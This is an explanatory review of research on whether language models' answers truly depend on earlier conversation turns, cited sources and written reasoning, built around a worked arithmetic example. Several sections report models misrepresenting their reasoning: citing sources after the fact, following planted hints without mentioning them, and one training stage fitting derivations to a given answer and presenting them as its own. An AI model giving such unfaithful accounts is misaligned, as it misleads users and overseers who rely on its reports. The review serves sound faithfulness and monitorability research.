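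In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested whether models recognize faulty reasoning they wrote themselves. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to answer a question correctly but give a wrong explanation. They then asked the same model whether the answer was correct and the explanation wrong. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the average was 0.58, which means the models answered yes about 79% of the time. When the explanation was supposed to be incomplete instead of wrong, the average was −0.08, slightly below chance.

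Some of these failures may have come from the writing rather than the grading, since a model that accidentally writes a good explanation is right to approve it later. High agreement doesn't necessarily show that the grading is reliable either, because a model that grades its own work may repeat its mistakes. In a medical comparison, the models that agreed with themselves more often also tended to repeat more of the errors that physicians had identified.

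### Citations added after the answer

A citation is a written step that links a statement to a source. In turn 3, the model might write "using the 1,140 from turn 2". A grader can confirm that turn 2 contains this number and that it supports the answer of 95. But the model could have recomputed the answer from the daily output and added the reference afterward.

Researchers have studied this mostly in systems that retrieve documents, answer a question from them and cite them. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also helped produce the statement. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can write this from memory and then cite a document that supports it, which the paper calls *post-rationalization*. Some systems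 work this way by design, producing the answer first and searching for sources afterward.

To look for it, they tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere trained to give answers with citations. They took a short phrase from an answer, usually two to four tokens long, added it to a document that the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked the question again. A few words without context shouldn't make the document a good source. But among the answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time when the document was random, and 57% of the time when it was relevant but previously uncited.

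*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article was still available.

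Overall, the citation moved to the altered passage for 9 to 15% of statements on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better. This makes sense, because the reward didn't depend on which passage they cited.

The control matters most when the answer already cited the altered passage for a different statement. In these cases, the model had cited every passage before the change, so the baseline for any citation was 100%. After the change, Khan and Bhuyan found a rate of 79 to 90%, so the added words had, if anything, reduced the citations, though the rate looks alarming without the baseline. When they counted only citations for the statement in question, the rate was 11 to 20%.

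Khan and Bhuyan also mention a more innocent explanation. Once the words are in the cartoon summary, it does contain part of the answer, so a model that cites it may be following the instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan didn't check individual cases to see how often this applies.

Even without that explanation, the test shows only that wording can determine which source a model cites. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the article both times, in which case only the new citation was wrong. Or it may have known the name from training, in which case neither citation was faithful. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) likewise treats as unverified the assumption that a cited document influenced the statement.

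Likewise, a valid calculation shows that the 1,140 supports the 95, but not that the model used the 1,140. *Diagnostic Analysis* explicitly treats its graphs as part of the output, not as the model's hidden reasoning, and a grader can build such a graph from the text after the answer is finished.

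## Removing or rewriting earlier turns

A more direct way to find out whether the model used the 1,140 is to change only that number and run turn 3 again. Changing one part of the context to see whether the answer changes is called an *intervention test*.

### Two edits to the workshop conversation

A tester could change the total in the turn 2 reply from 1,140 good parts to 1,200. A model that uses this total would then divide it by 12 and answer 100, while a model that starts again from 240 parts a day would still answer 95.

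The tester can also change a fact and leave the results calculated from it unchanged. If the tester changes the defect rate in the user's turn 1 message to 10% but keeps 228 and 1,140 in the replies, a model that uses the 1,140 answers 95, while one that recomputes from the user's figures answers 90.

| How the model reaches its answer | Total rewritten to 1,200 | Defect rate changed to 10% |
|---|---|---|
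| Divides the total from turn 2 | 100 | 95 |
| Starts from the user's figures | 95 | 90 |
| Starts from the 228 in turn 1 | 95 | 95 |
| Subtracts the days from the boxes | 95 | 95 |
| Always says 95 | 95 | 95 |

If the tester changes only the defect rate, an answer of 95 could come from four of these five models. Rewriting the total distinguishes the first of them from the rest. To find out whether a model starts from the 228, the tester would have to change that number too.

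The number 1,200 is also the workshop's weekly output including defective parts, so a model that recomputes the output but doesn't subtract them would answer 100 without using turn 2. A better choice would be 1,176, which gives 98 boxes, because no obvious mistake leads to 98.

A specific prediction like this matters because errors in a conversation can affect later answers in other ways. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models became less accurate at a later turn as the researchers put more errors into their earlier answers. Larger size didn't reduce this effect, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show it. If the workshop model answers 93 after the edit, the wrong total may have affected its answer in some way, but an answer of 98 is much better evidence that it divided that total by 12.

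Since the model's replies are partly random, the tester should run both versions of the conversation many times. If 98 appears in 1 of 50 runs of the original conversation and in 36 of 50 runs of the edited one, the edit raised its frequency by 70 percentage points. This describes how the model tends to respond to this conversation, but doesn't establish what it did in the original run.

#### When the model notices the edit

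A model that answers 95 after the edit may still have read the 1,200 in turn 2, compared it with 228 × 5, and corrected it to 1,140. In the original conversation, the same check would have found no error, and the model would have divided the total from turn 2 by 12. Yet its answers after both edits can match those of a model that always recomputes the total. The 70 points above therefore probably underestimate how often the model relies on the total from turn 2.

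Sometimes the model mentions the correction in its reply. If it makes the correction in hidden reasoning, the tester sees only the 95.

Whether a model notices that an earlier answer was changed depends on what else is in the context. If an earlier reply includes its working, changing only the final figure leaves the correct number in the working. *Cognitive Decision Routing in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a design that can measure this by keeping a model's earlier calculation, changing one digit of the proposed answer after it, and comparing the result with versions that omit the calculation.

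A tester could also remove the user's figures, so that the model has nothing to check the 1,200 against. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), models kept a summary of an earlier conversation that contained a wrong conclusion. They repeated the error even after being told it was wrong if the summary left out the facts behind it, but the same correction worked if the summary kept them. Removing the figures from the workshop conversation, however, would force the model to use the total or decline to answer, so the test would show only that the model can use the total when it has no alternative.

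### A task revealed piece by piece

Most of the published experiments remove or replace whole replies. Several use a method from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), which splits tasks that normally fit in one message across several messages. One task asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user, played by another language model, first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives his speed, the target and the melting rate in later messages.

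The correct answer is 5 hours, because Jay gains 12 snowballs an hour. A model that answers before the melting is mentioned will probably give 3 hours. That answer then stays in the conversation and can influence its next answer.

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on 600 tasks of six kinds. On average, the models scored 39% lower when the information arrived in pieces. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The researchers attributed the drop partly to models relying too heavily on their own earlier, incorrect attempts.

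They also found large differences between repeated runs of the same task. In the split version, the gap between a model's best and worst runs averaged about 50 points out of 100. It was still around 30 for the two models they tested at temperature 0, which should remove most of the randomness. An edited conversation can therefore end differently for reasons unrelated to the edit.

### Planted answers

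The closest published match to the workshop test is *The Cost of Conversation* (Suresh, Sonale and colleagues, 2026), which asked models questions about videos, such as which object the user was thinking of, and gave one clue per turn. The video frames stayed in the context, so a model could always work out the answer again. The researchers then edited the model's earlier replies and had it write its last reply again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 3,218 questions.

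| Model | Own replies kept | Replies deleted | Replaced by "Noted." | Wrong answer planted | Right answer planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.6 | 50.8 | 47.1 | 15.7 | 92.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 35.1 | 45.1 | 42.5 | 17.6 | 78.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 40.4 | 52.5 | 49.2 | 23.2 | 70.7 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 22.4 | 24.8 | 21.7 | 5.9 | 90.5 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 20.8 | 27.1 | 7.9 | 8.9 | 76.9 |
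| GPT-4.1 | 48.2 | 53.8 | 55.1 | 46.0 | 59.1 |

LLaVA-Video-7B answered 22% of the questions correctly when the earlier replies in the conversation were its own. When the right answer was planted in an earlier reply, it answered 91% correctly, so it must have taken most of these answers from the conversation. GPT-4.1 depended much less on the planted answers. Its accuracy differed by 13 points between right and wrong planted answers, compared with 48 to 85 points for the other models. It may have given less weight to its earlier replies or checked them against the video more often.

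Repeating a planted answer is simpler than deriving a new one from it, and a model may be good at one but bad at the other. The reply in turn 2 of the workshop conversation contains 1,140, so a model that uses it still has to divide to get 95.

Suresh and colleagues also edited the source material, as the tester does by changing the defect rate. They greyed out either the frames that contained the evidence for the answer or an equal number of other frames. A model that works from the video should lose more accuracy when the evidence is missing. Which frames were missing mattered much less when the context included the model's earlier replies than when all the clues came in one message. Deleting the replies made all seven models more sensitive to which frames were missing. This suggests that the models had been relying on their replies instead of the video, though a model that is right less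 often also has fewer correct answers to lose.

The "Noted." column shows that a neutral replacement can itself do harm. It cut Kimi-VL-A3B's accuracy from 20.8% to 7.9%, whereas deleting the replies raised it to 27.1%. If the researchers had tried only the replacement, they might have concluded that this model needed its earlier replies.

### Real conversations without the model's replies

All of these tasks are artificial. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* also tested 350 real conversations of 5 to 10 turns, with Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2. The models answered the users' later messages with five versions of the context:

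- the full conversation
- the user's messages, with a placeholder for each reply
- the user's messages, with a one-sentence summary of each reply
- only the previous turn and the new message
- only the new message

GPT-5 compared each answer with the one based on the full conversation. Its verdicts on quality matched a human's in 74 of 80 cases. Summaries worked about as well as the full replies for three of the four models, as did keeping only the previous turn. Placeholders lowered quality modestly, and only one model stayed close to its usual level. Giving the models only the new message was clearly worse for all four.

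In this comparison, the earlier replies came from the assistants that the users had originally talked to. When the researchers used each model's own replies instead, removing those replies often made little difference to the quality of its later answers.

One reason is that a model could answer many user messages without seeing anything earlier. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the later user messages as self-contained in this sense. Another 30.5% gave concrete feedback, such as a request to use Python instead of Java, and the remaining 33.1% referred back to something without giving such feedback. The workshop question about boxes is not self-contained, but the user's earlier messages contain everything needed to answer it, so a model could answer it without seeing its own earlier replies.

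A model may use its earlier replies even if removing them leaves the quality of its answers about the same. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used a method called UMAP and later wrote "use t-SNE instead". With its earlier reply in the context, the model copied a setting meant for UMAP into the new code, causing a bug. It wrote correct code when that reply was removed. The copied setting shows what the model took from its earlier reply, which a quality score would not show.

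The researchers looked for such carryover in 729 replies by GPT-5.2 and found it in 104. For the 96 cases in the three main categories, they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and generated new answers. The carryover disappeared in all 96. This shows that length alone didn't cause it, but the result was partly guaranteed, because a model can't copy a setting that is no longer in the conversation.

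In one of these tests, GPT-5.2 wrote that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies" and apologized for them. It had noticed the edit but assumed it had written the text itself. A model could likewise mistake the 1,200 for its own error and correct it without saying so.

### Replies replaced by "Acknowledged"

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran a much larger removal test with 627 tasks, split as in Laban and colleagues, and five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. After each conversation finished, they replaced every reply except the last with the single word "Acknowledged". They left the user's messages unchanged and had the same model write the last reply again.

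Across 2,973 pairs of original and edited conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 with editing, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the change varied widely by task and model. The score rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calls to software functions and fell by 0.133 on programming tasks. It rose by 0.036 on database queries, which could be chance, and changed less on the other tasks. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149 on average, while the other four models' scores rose.

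The loss in programming may occur because an earlier reply can contain most of the finished program, which the model must write again if that reply is removed. For function calls, an early guess about missing details may do more harm than good.

Four of the six kinds of task have answers that are simply right or wrong. Among these 1,924 conversations, the edit had the following effect:

| Original result | Conversations | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit |
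|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 595 | 303 (50.9%) | 292 (49.1%) |
| Right | 1,329 | 1,134 (85.3%) | 195 (14.7%) |

#### Controlling for length

"Acknowledged" is much shorter than most replies, so the models may have done better because their input was shorter. To test this, Li and colleagues repeated the word until the replacement had as many words as the original reply. In 264 conversations, the short version raised the score by 0.069 and the long version by 0.068. Shorter text therefore doesn't explain the gain, although the long version and the original reply may still differ in their number of tokens.

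This control can't rule out an effect of the word "Acknowledged" itself. A long row of them is unusual in a conversation, and some models may react badly to it, as Kimi-VL-A3B did to "Noted."

#### What the 195 lost successes mean

There are two problems with concluding that 14.7% of the correct answers depended on earlier replies and the other 85.3% did not.

A model can still answer correctly after the removal of earlier replies it had used, because it can fall back on the user's figures. A correct answer after the removal therefore shows only that the replies weren't necessary. This problem affects all the split tasks, because the user's messages together contain the full instructions.

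Some answers would also have changed without the edit. If 10% of the correct answers had turned wrong in an unedited rerun, the edit would account for only about 5 of the 14.7 percentage points. The same applies to the 303 failures that became successes. Measuring this would require rerunning the same conversations without edits.

Li and colleagues ran this control, but only for 40 selected conversations with Qwen3-14B. The edited versions scored 0.358 higher than unedited reruns, so replacing the replies clearly helped in these cases. But we can learn little from this control about how often correct answers change without any edit, which we would need to know to interpret the 14.7%.

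Success rates can also greatly understate how much the earlier conversation affects what a model writes. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models revise a text until it met exact requirements, such as a word count. When a model kept producing the same failed draft, they deleted the earlier conversation but kept the current draft and the feedback on it. For Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the chance of a new draft on the next attempt by 42 percentage points, but raised the chance of eventually meeting the requirements by only 11. For GLM-4 9B, the figures were 49 and 5 points. In other combinations of model and task, deleting the conversation made a new draft less likely, by up to 61 points.

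#### One reply at a time

Replacing all the replies can't show which of them mattered, so Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time and had the model write all the later ones again. In the workshop conversation, this would mean replacing the reply in turn 1 and having the model write new replies in turns 2 and 3, then separately replacing the reply in turn 2 and having the model write a new reply in turn 3.

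They did this for 237 conversations and obtained 1,440 usable edits. On average, 31.5% of the edits in a conversation improved the final score, 57.6% left it unchanged and 10.8% lowered it. At least one edit helped in 151 conversations (63.7%). The edited reply's distance from the end of the conversation made almost no difference.

On tasks with right or wrong answers, at least one edit turned failure into success in 76 of 157 conversations, or 48.4%. Rerunning the conversations without edits might have done about as well, because each conversation had about six chances to succeed. If an unedited rerun succeeded 10% of the time and the attempts were independent, six reruns would produce at least one success in 1 − 0.9⁶ = 47% of conversations.

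The unedited reruns show that chance isn't the whole explanation. In the same 40 Qwen3-14B conversations, the edits raised the score by 0.085 more than rerunning the later turns with the original reply in place. Of 219 edits, 57 led to a better result than the unedited rerun, 35 to a worse one and 127 to the same result. The researchers also ran 60 edits with large effects twice more each. In 43 cases, the edit had the same effect in all three runs, whether it helped, hurt or made no difference. All of these runs used temperature 0.

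For our question, the biggest limitation is the choice of conversations. Li and colleagues edited single replies only in conversations where the model had done worse than it did with the whole task in one message. On tasks with right or wrong answers, every edited conversation had therefore ended in a wrong answer. The experiment shows which replies contributed to failures, but not which contributed to correct answers, so we can't use it to decide whether a correct 95 came from the 1,140. Deciding that would require editing single replies in conversations that ended in a correct answer, preferably by changing a number rather than inserting a neutral word, and rerunning the unedited conversations for comparison.

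#### Measurements inside the model

Li and colleagues also looked at what the edits changed inside Qwen3-14B. Each layer of the network passes on a list of numbers for every token. They compared these lists at the end of each later user message when the context contained the original reply and when it contained "Acknowledged" instead. They measured the difference as 1 minus the cosine similarity, so a difference of 0 means the two lists point in the same direction.

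Within the same conversation, edits that improved the result changed these numbers slightly more than edits that did not affect the result. This comparison used 46 conversations that contained both kinds of edit. Pooling all the edits reversed the relationship, because the two groups contained different mixes of tasks.

A larger change inside the model could accompany a better answer without causing it. The researchers tested for a causal link by copying the numbers from the original run back into the edited run, one layer at a time, and checking whether this undid the improvement. For tasks that involve describing a table in words, the results were broadly similar in two groups of conversations, but those in the second group were too uncertain to rule out chance. The amount of attention the model paid to a reply did not indicate whether replacing it would help, and none of the other measurements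 gave the same result on every task.

### Testing commercial models

People who run an open model themselves can change anything in its context, but those who test a commercial model through its API can make only the changes the provider accepts. Hidden reasoning complicates this.

For several recent Claude models, Anthropic's API checks whether the text before a piece of earlier reasoning has changed. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the check applies to all accounts that use Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since August 31, 2026 that use any of four other models. If the text has changed, the API returns an error. Developers can choose to have the API remove the affected reasoning instead, and the model then answers without it.

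An edit can therefore change two things at once. The defect rate appears in turn 1, before any of the model's reasoning. If a tester changes it to 10% and accepts the removal of the reasoning that follows, the model also loses its reasoning from turns 1 and 2. An answer of 90 might then mean that the model normally recomputes, or that it recomputed only because its earlier reasoning was gone.

Rewriting the total in turn 2 causes the opposite problem. The reasoning behind that reply comes before it, so it can stay in the context under the rule as Anthropic describes it. That reasoning may still contain the original total, 1,140, and a model that answers 95 after the edit may have found 1,140 there.

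A tester can avoid both problems by omitting the earlier reasoning from both the original and the edited conversation, which Anthropic allows when no tool calls are involved. The two versions then differ only in their visible text. However, if the model kept its earlier reasoning during the user's actual conversation, the result no longer applies to that conversation.

On models that support both options, OpenAI's setting for earlier reasoning lets a tester isolate the effect of the hidden reasoning by running the same unedited conversation with and without the reasoning from earlier turns. On a problem as easy as the workshop one, the model will probably answer 95 both times, so a harder problem would be more informative. If the model is right in 95% of many runs with its earlier reasoning and in 70% without it, that reasoning helped to produce some of the correct answers.

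Someone who has only a chat window can still correct a fact in a new message and check whether the model repeats the old result. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), users replaced one of their requirements partway through a conversation. Across ten models, 649 answers were right without the change but wrong with it, and 201 of these (31%) still contained the old content, counting those that mentioned it only in an explanation. If the workshop user corrected the defect rate to 10% in turn 3, an answer of 95 would suggest that the model had kept using the old total, while 90 would show that it can recompute when prompted by a correction.

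## Testing whether the written reasoning drives the answer

Testers can also intervene within a single reply, on the steps that a model writes before its answer. Suppose the model writes this in turn 3 of the workshop conversation:

1. 240 × 5 = 1,200 parts a week.
2. 5% of these, or 60, are defective, which leaves 1,140.
3. 1,140 / 12 = 95 boxes.

Researchers call such a series of steps a *chain of thought*, whether it appears in the reasoning tokens or in the visible reply. A step is *load-bearing* if changing its content changes the answer. The usual tests go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), in which Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short, removed steps or corrupted them, and found that the answers often stayed the same.

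### Cutting the reasoning short or deleting a step

A tester can cut the chain short by keeping only step 1 and making the model answer immediately. If it still answers 95, it didn't need to write out the other steps. This may be common: *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

In the most drastic version, the model writes no reasoning at all. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, call the resulting loss of accuracy *necessity*:

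necessity = accuracy with reasoning − accuracy when answering immediately

One test measured the necessity of written reasoning for eleven models on short puzzles. One kind of puzzle asks for the remainder after dividing the product of two large numbers by 4. Most models needed to write out their work. Necessity was 0.44 to 0.56 for GPT-5.5, but at most 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.8. Only the last two digits of each number affect the remainder, so a model that knows this shortcut has little to write down. On logic puzzles that most of the models could solve immediately, gpt-oss-120b needed its written reasoning. Whether a puzzle requires written reasoning can therefore depend on the model.

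The result of deleting a single step is harder to interpret. If the tester removes step 2, step 3 still contains the 1,140. If the tester also removes step 3 and has the model write it again, the model can work out the missing number. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) give both reasons for altering the model's weights instead of the text in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*.

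### Corrupting a step and letting the model continue

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a large corruption test. They started with questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, and then did the following:

1. They chose a step about a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the solution.
2. They corrupted it, for example by changing a number, reversing a conclusion or confidently asserting a wrong answer.
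3. They deleted everything after that step and had the model continue from there.
4. They compared the new answer with the original one.

In one example, someone with 5 apples buys 3 more, but the corrupted step changes the 3 to 7, for a total of 12. The model has ignored the error if it continues with 8 apples and no comment, corrected it if it points out that the 7 should be 3, and followed it if it answers 12.

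The main experiment produced 21,238 continuations from Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school math), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). Gemma's ordinary accuracy was 86.5% on GSM8K, 74.8% on MMLU and 57.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu repeated the test with Llama-3.1-8B and with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, a small model trained for reasoning.

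| Questions | Gemma: ignored | Gemma: corrected | Gemma: followed | Llama: followed | DeepSeek: followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma followed errors more often on harder questions, but the kind of error differed too, since only the GSM8K solutions had altered numbers and operations. Jia and Mu therefore tested both altered calculations and false statements on easy and hard arithmetic. Altered calculations misled Gemma in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on the multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard. False statements misled it in 6.5% and 18.6% of cases. The size of a numerical error hardly mattered, since adding 1 to a number misled Gemma about as often as doubling it and adding 3.

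The same trend appears within MMLU, where the format and the kinds of error stay the same. Gemma followed 7.5% of the errors in high-school psychology, where its accuracy was 93%, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where its accuracy was 36%. Written steps seem to matter most when a model is near the limit of its ability.

The workshop question is closer to GSM8K. A model that can solve it easily would probably still answer 95 if a step in its written reasoning were corrupted, so a neat calculation in turn 3 is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer. A calculation is better evidence when the problem is hard for the model.

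#### Why the model has to continue

A simpler test would show the model the corrupted reasoning and ask for the final answer in a new turn. Jia and Mu decided against this because a new turn lets the model work out the answer again from the question. Every test on a multi-turn conversation has this problem, since turn 3 is always a new turn.

Making the model continue from the middle of its solution reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the model can still see the original question. On GSM8K, Gemma usually reached the right answer without using the corrupted step. In the workshop conversation, a model could also recover from a corrupted step 2 by taking the 1,140 from turn 2.

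#### How reliable the three categories are

Jia and Mu used a language model to label whether Gemma had ignored or corrected an error, and the labels depended heavily on the instructions. The model labeled the same 15,336 continuations with correct answers under four versions of the instructions, and the share labeled as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Much of the difference comes from cases in which Gemma calculates with the right number without comment, which one version may count as correcting the error and another as ignoring it.

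Two people also labeled 500 continuations without seeing the judge's verdicts, and agreed with each other on 97.4%. Of 119 continuations that the published results count as corrected, they labeled 86 as ignoring the error. The figures in the table's "corrected" column are therefore probably too high.

Whether the model followed the error is a more stable category because it depends on the final answer being wrong, and the two people agreed on it in every case. But they also found that the automatic scoring had marked some correct answers on BIG-Bench Hard as wrong. In a small random sample, they put the rate of followed errors on that benchmark at 24%, compared with 44% under the published labels. The rates were 15% on MMLU and 0% on GSM8K, so the order of the benchmarks is the same, but the 40.9% in the table is probably an overestimate.

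#### The model trained for reasoning

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B followed far fewer errors than Llama, and fewer than Gemma on the two harder sets. Jia and Mu suggest that its training gave it a stronger habit of checking. But they had only 1,603 continuations from it, and they corrupted the numbered steps that it writes after its thinking. If the thinking was still in the context, the model could have found the correct result there, and its answer may depend on the thinking and very little on the numbered steps.

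All three models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the rates may be quite different for today's leading models.

### Decoration or checking

If a model still reaches the correct answer after a step in its written reasoning is corrupted, it may never have needed that step. It may also have noticed the mistake and corrected it, as with an edited total in turn 2, so recovery doesn't prove that the step was unnecessary.

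Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* that models often check their work without writing the check down. They began a model's thinking with an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and let it continue. In one case, the thinking ended with $20, but the model then correctly answered $18. On GSM8K questions, three DeepSeek-R1 models gave a right answer after wrong thinking in 55 to 78% of cases and explicitly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B explicitly corrected it much more often, in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on harder math problems.

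Phan and colleagues considered two other explanations for the pattern. The first was that the models had memorized the answers, but the pattern persisted on new problems that had never been public. The second was that the models ignored their thinking and solved the problem again when writing the answer. But the pattern also persisted in a version that hid the question and in another that made the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above".

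Neither version fully rules out the possibility that the model solved the problem again from scratch. The thinking may repeat the figures from the question, which would let the model start over even when the question is hidden. A model can also write "Based on my thinking above" without using that thinking.

Models also seem to recover less often from their own mistakes than from planted ones. Without planted errors, R1-8B's thinking reached a wrong conclusion on 17.5% of GSM8K questions, and its final answer was right in only about one in nine of those cases. This is probably because its own mistakes occur mostly on questions it can't solve, whereas the researchers planted errors in both easy and hard questions. High recovery rates after planted errors therefore don't show that a model would catch its own mistake in an earlier turn.

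Some evidence suggests that models can learn to recover from mistakes in their reasoning. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) trained one version of Qwen3-4B on ordinary problems and another on a mixture that included solutions with a mistake at the start. Both solved 41% of normal test problems. When the solution began with a mistake, the version trained on the mixture solved 24 of 100 problems and the other solved 19, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

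A third condition would help separate decoration from checking. A tester could give the model the correct step, a corrupted step or no step, on problems it doesn't always solve. If its accuracy is 90% in all three conditions, the step is decoration. If its accuracy is 90% with the correct step and 70% in the other two conditions, the model uses the step when it is right and recovers about as well from a wrong step as from a missing one.

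### Hints that the model doesn't mention

The tests above change the written reasoning. Another kind of test adds a hint to the question, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)", and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. If the model normally answers C without the hint but answers A with it, the hint probably influenced the answer.

Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models often justified such answers without mentioning what had biased them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that reasoning models mentioned the hints they used less than 20% of the time, according to Jia and Mu's summary. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) writes the usual score as a fraction:

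score = answers that changed to the hinted one and credit the hint / all answers that changed to the hinted one

If a hint changes 40 answers and the reasoning credits it in 10 of them, the score is 25%. Some of the 40 may have changed by chance. To reduce this problem, *CRoS* (2026) uses open-ended questions that the model normally gets right, with hints that suggest a wrong answer, since a model is unlikely to guess that particular answer.

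#### Results for newer models

Dhoot and colleagues gave each of eleven models 60 difficult science questions that it could normally answer, with a wrong answer planted in a block of data around the question. They counted how often a model chose the planted answer without acknowledging it, and subtracted how often it chose the same answer when it was not planted. The difference was 38 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 3 points for both gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3, with the other models in between.

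They then disguised the hint as a small calculation, such as adding the positions of two letters in the alphabet and taking the remainder after division by 4. The difference for GPT-5.5 fell to 5 points, and for most models it was close to zero. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed these hints often, but almost always wrote out the calculation. This supports a 2025 argument by Emmons and colleagues that a model has to reveal information it can't process without writing. The experiment can't rule out that the models were also less willing to follow a hint that took effort. The 1,140 in turn 2 is more like the simple hint, since a model can use it without writing.

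Dhoot and colleagues also compared stages in the training of OLMo-3, an open model. After an early stage, the model often worked out the right answer, noted that it conflicted with the planted one, and openly gave the planted one instead. After the next stage, the model followed fewer hints, but it more often found a way to derive the planted answer and presented the result as its own. A grader reading such a derivation would see no sign that the model had fitted it to a given answer.

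Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, with six kinds of hint. Anthropic had stopped relying on such tests because its recent models supposedly no longer followed hints, but Redwood found that every Claude model still followed them. The GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed wrong hints most often, and they rarely mentioned the hints.

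One of Redwood's hints is an earlier assistant reply, written by the researchers, that already gives an answer. The user then asks the assistant to explain its reasoning. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept to the same answer, it almost never credited the earlier reply. This result is the closest of these to the workshop question, but the user's message also told the model "Don't anchor on your previous response", which may have discouraged it from mentioning that reply.

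All thirty models credited a hint less often when it was correct than when it was wrong, typically by 34 percentage points. The typical gap shrank to 19 points when Redwood removed questions that a model sometimes got right without the hint. The size of the gap is uncertain because most models had only a few dozen questions suitable for testing correct hints. This matters for correct answers like 95, since a model may be least likely to mention an earlier result when that result is right.

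The scores also depend on which model grades the texts. Claude 3 Opus found far fewer acknowledgments than Claude Opus 4.8 in the same texts. Redwood could not reproduce the earlier results for DeepSeek-R1. For the GPT and Gemini models and the newest Claude models, the judge saw only summaries of the reasoning, which may leave out a hint that the full reasoning mentions. Neither study tested a GPT-6 model.

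#### Asking the model whether it used turn 2

These experiments examine what a model writes while answering, but a user is more likely to ask afterward, "Did you use the total from turn 2?" A "yes" may be plausible but untrue, like a citation added after the answer, and the reasoning behind the 95 may no longer be in the context.

If the model's reasoning doesn't mention turn 2, that is only weak evidence that the model didn't use it. Suppose the model is equally likely to have used the 1,140 or not, mentions it 20% of the time when it did, and never mentions it otherwise. If the reasoning doesn't mention the number, the chance that the model used it falls only from 50% to 44%.

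The hint score also leaves out the cases that matter most here, because it counts an answer only if the hint changed it. A model that has the user's figures would probably answer 95 with or without the reply in turn 2. To test whether a model's reports are reliable, a tester could change the total in many conversations, check whether the answer changes with it, and ask the model each time whether it used turn 2. If the model reports using turn 2 equally often whether or not its answer changed with the total, its reports are unreliable.

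### Measuring how much a step matters

Some researchers measure dependence between steps as a matter of degree. In *FACT-E* (2026), Sun, Zuo and colleagues split a chain at some point and have a language model write a faulty continuation of the first part. An evaluator, also a language model, then chooses between the faulty continuation and the original. The researchers repeat this with different splits and different kinds of error. The share of comparisons that the original wins, *F*, measures how well the steps fit together. They multiply it by *C*, the evaluator's confidence that the chain leads to the correct answer:

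*R* = *F* × *C*

In one example, a model is asked to calculate 1 raised to a very large power. It correctly answers 1, but its reasoning includes the irrelevant statement that any number to the power of 0 is 1. The reasoning chain scores 0.596.

If the workshop model guessed 95 and then wrote "1,140 / 12 = 95", the evaluator would probably rate that calculation above a faulty alternative. *FACT-E* therefore tests whether the written method is sound more than whether the answer depended on it.

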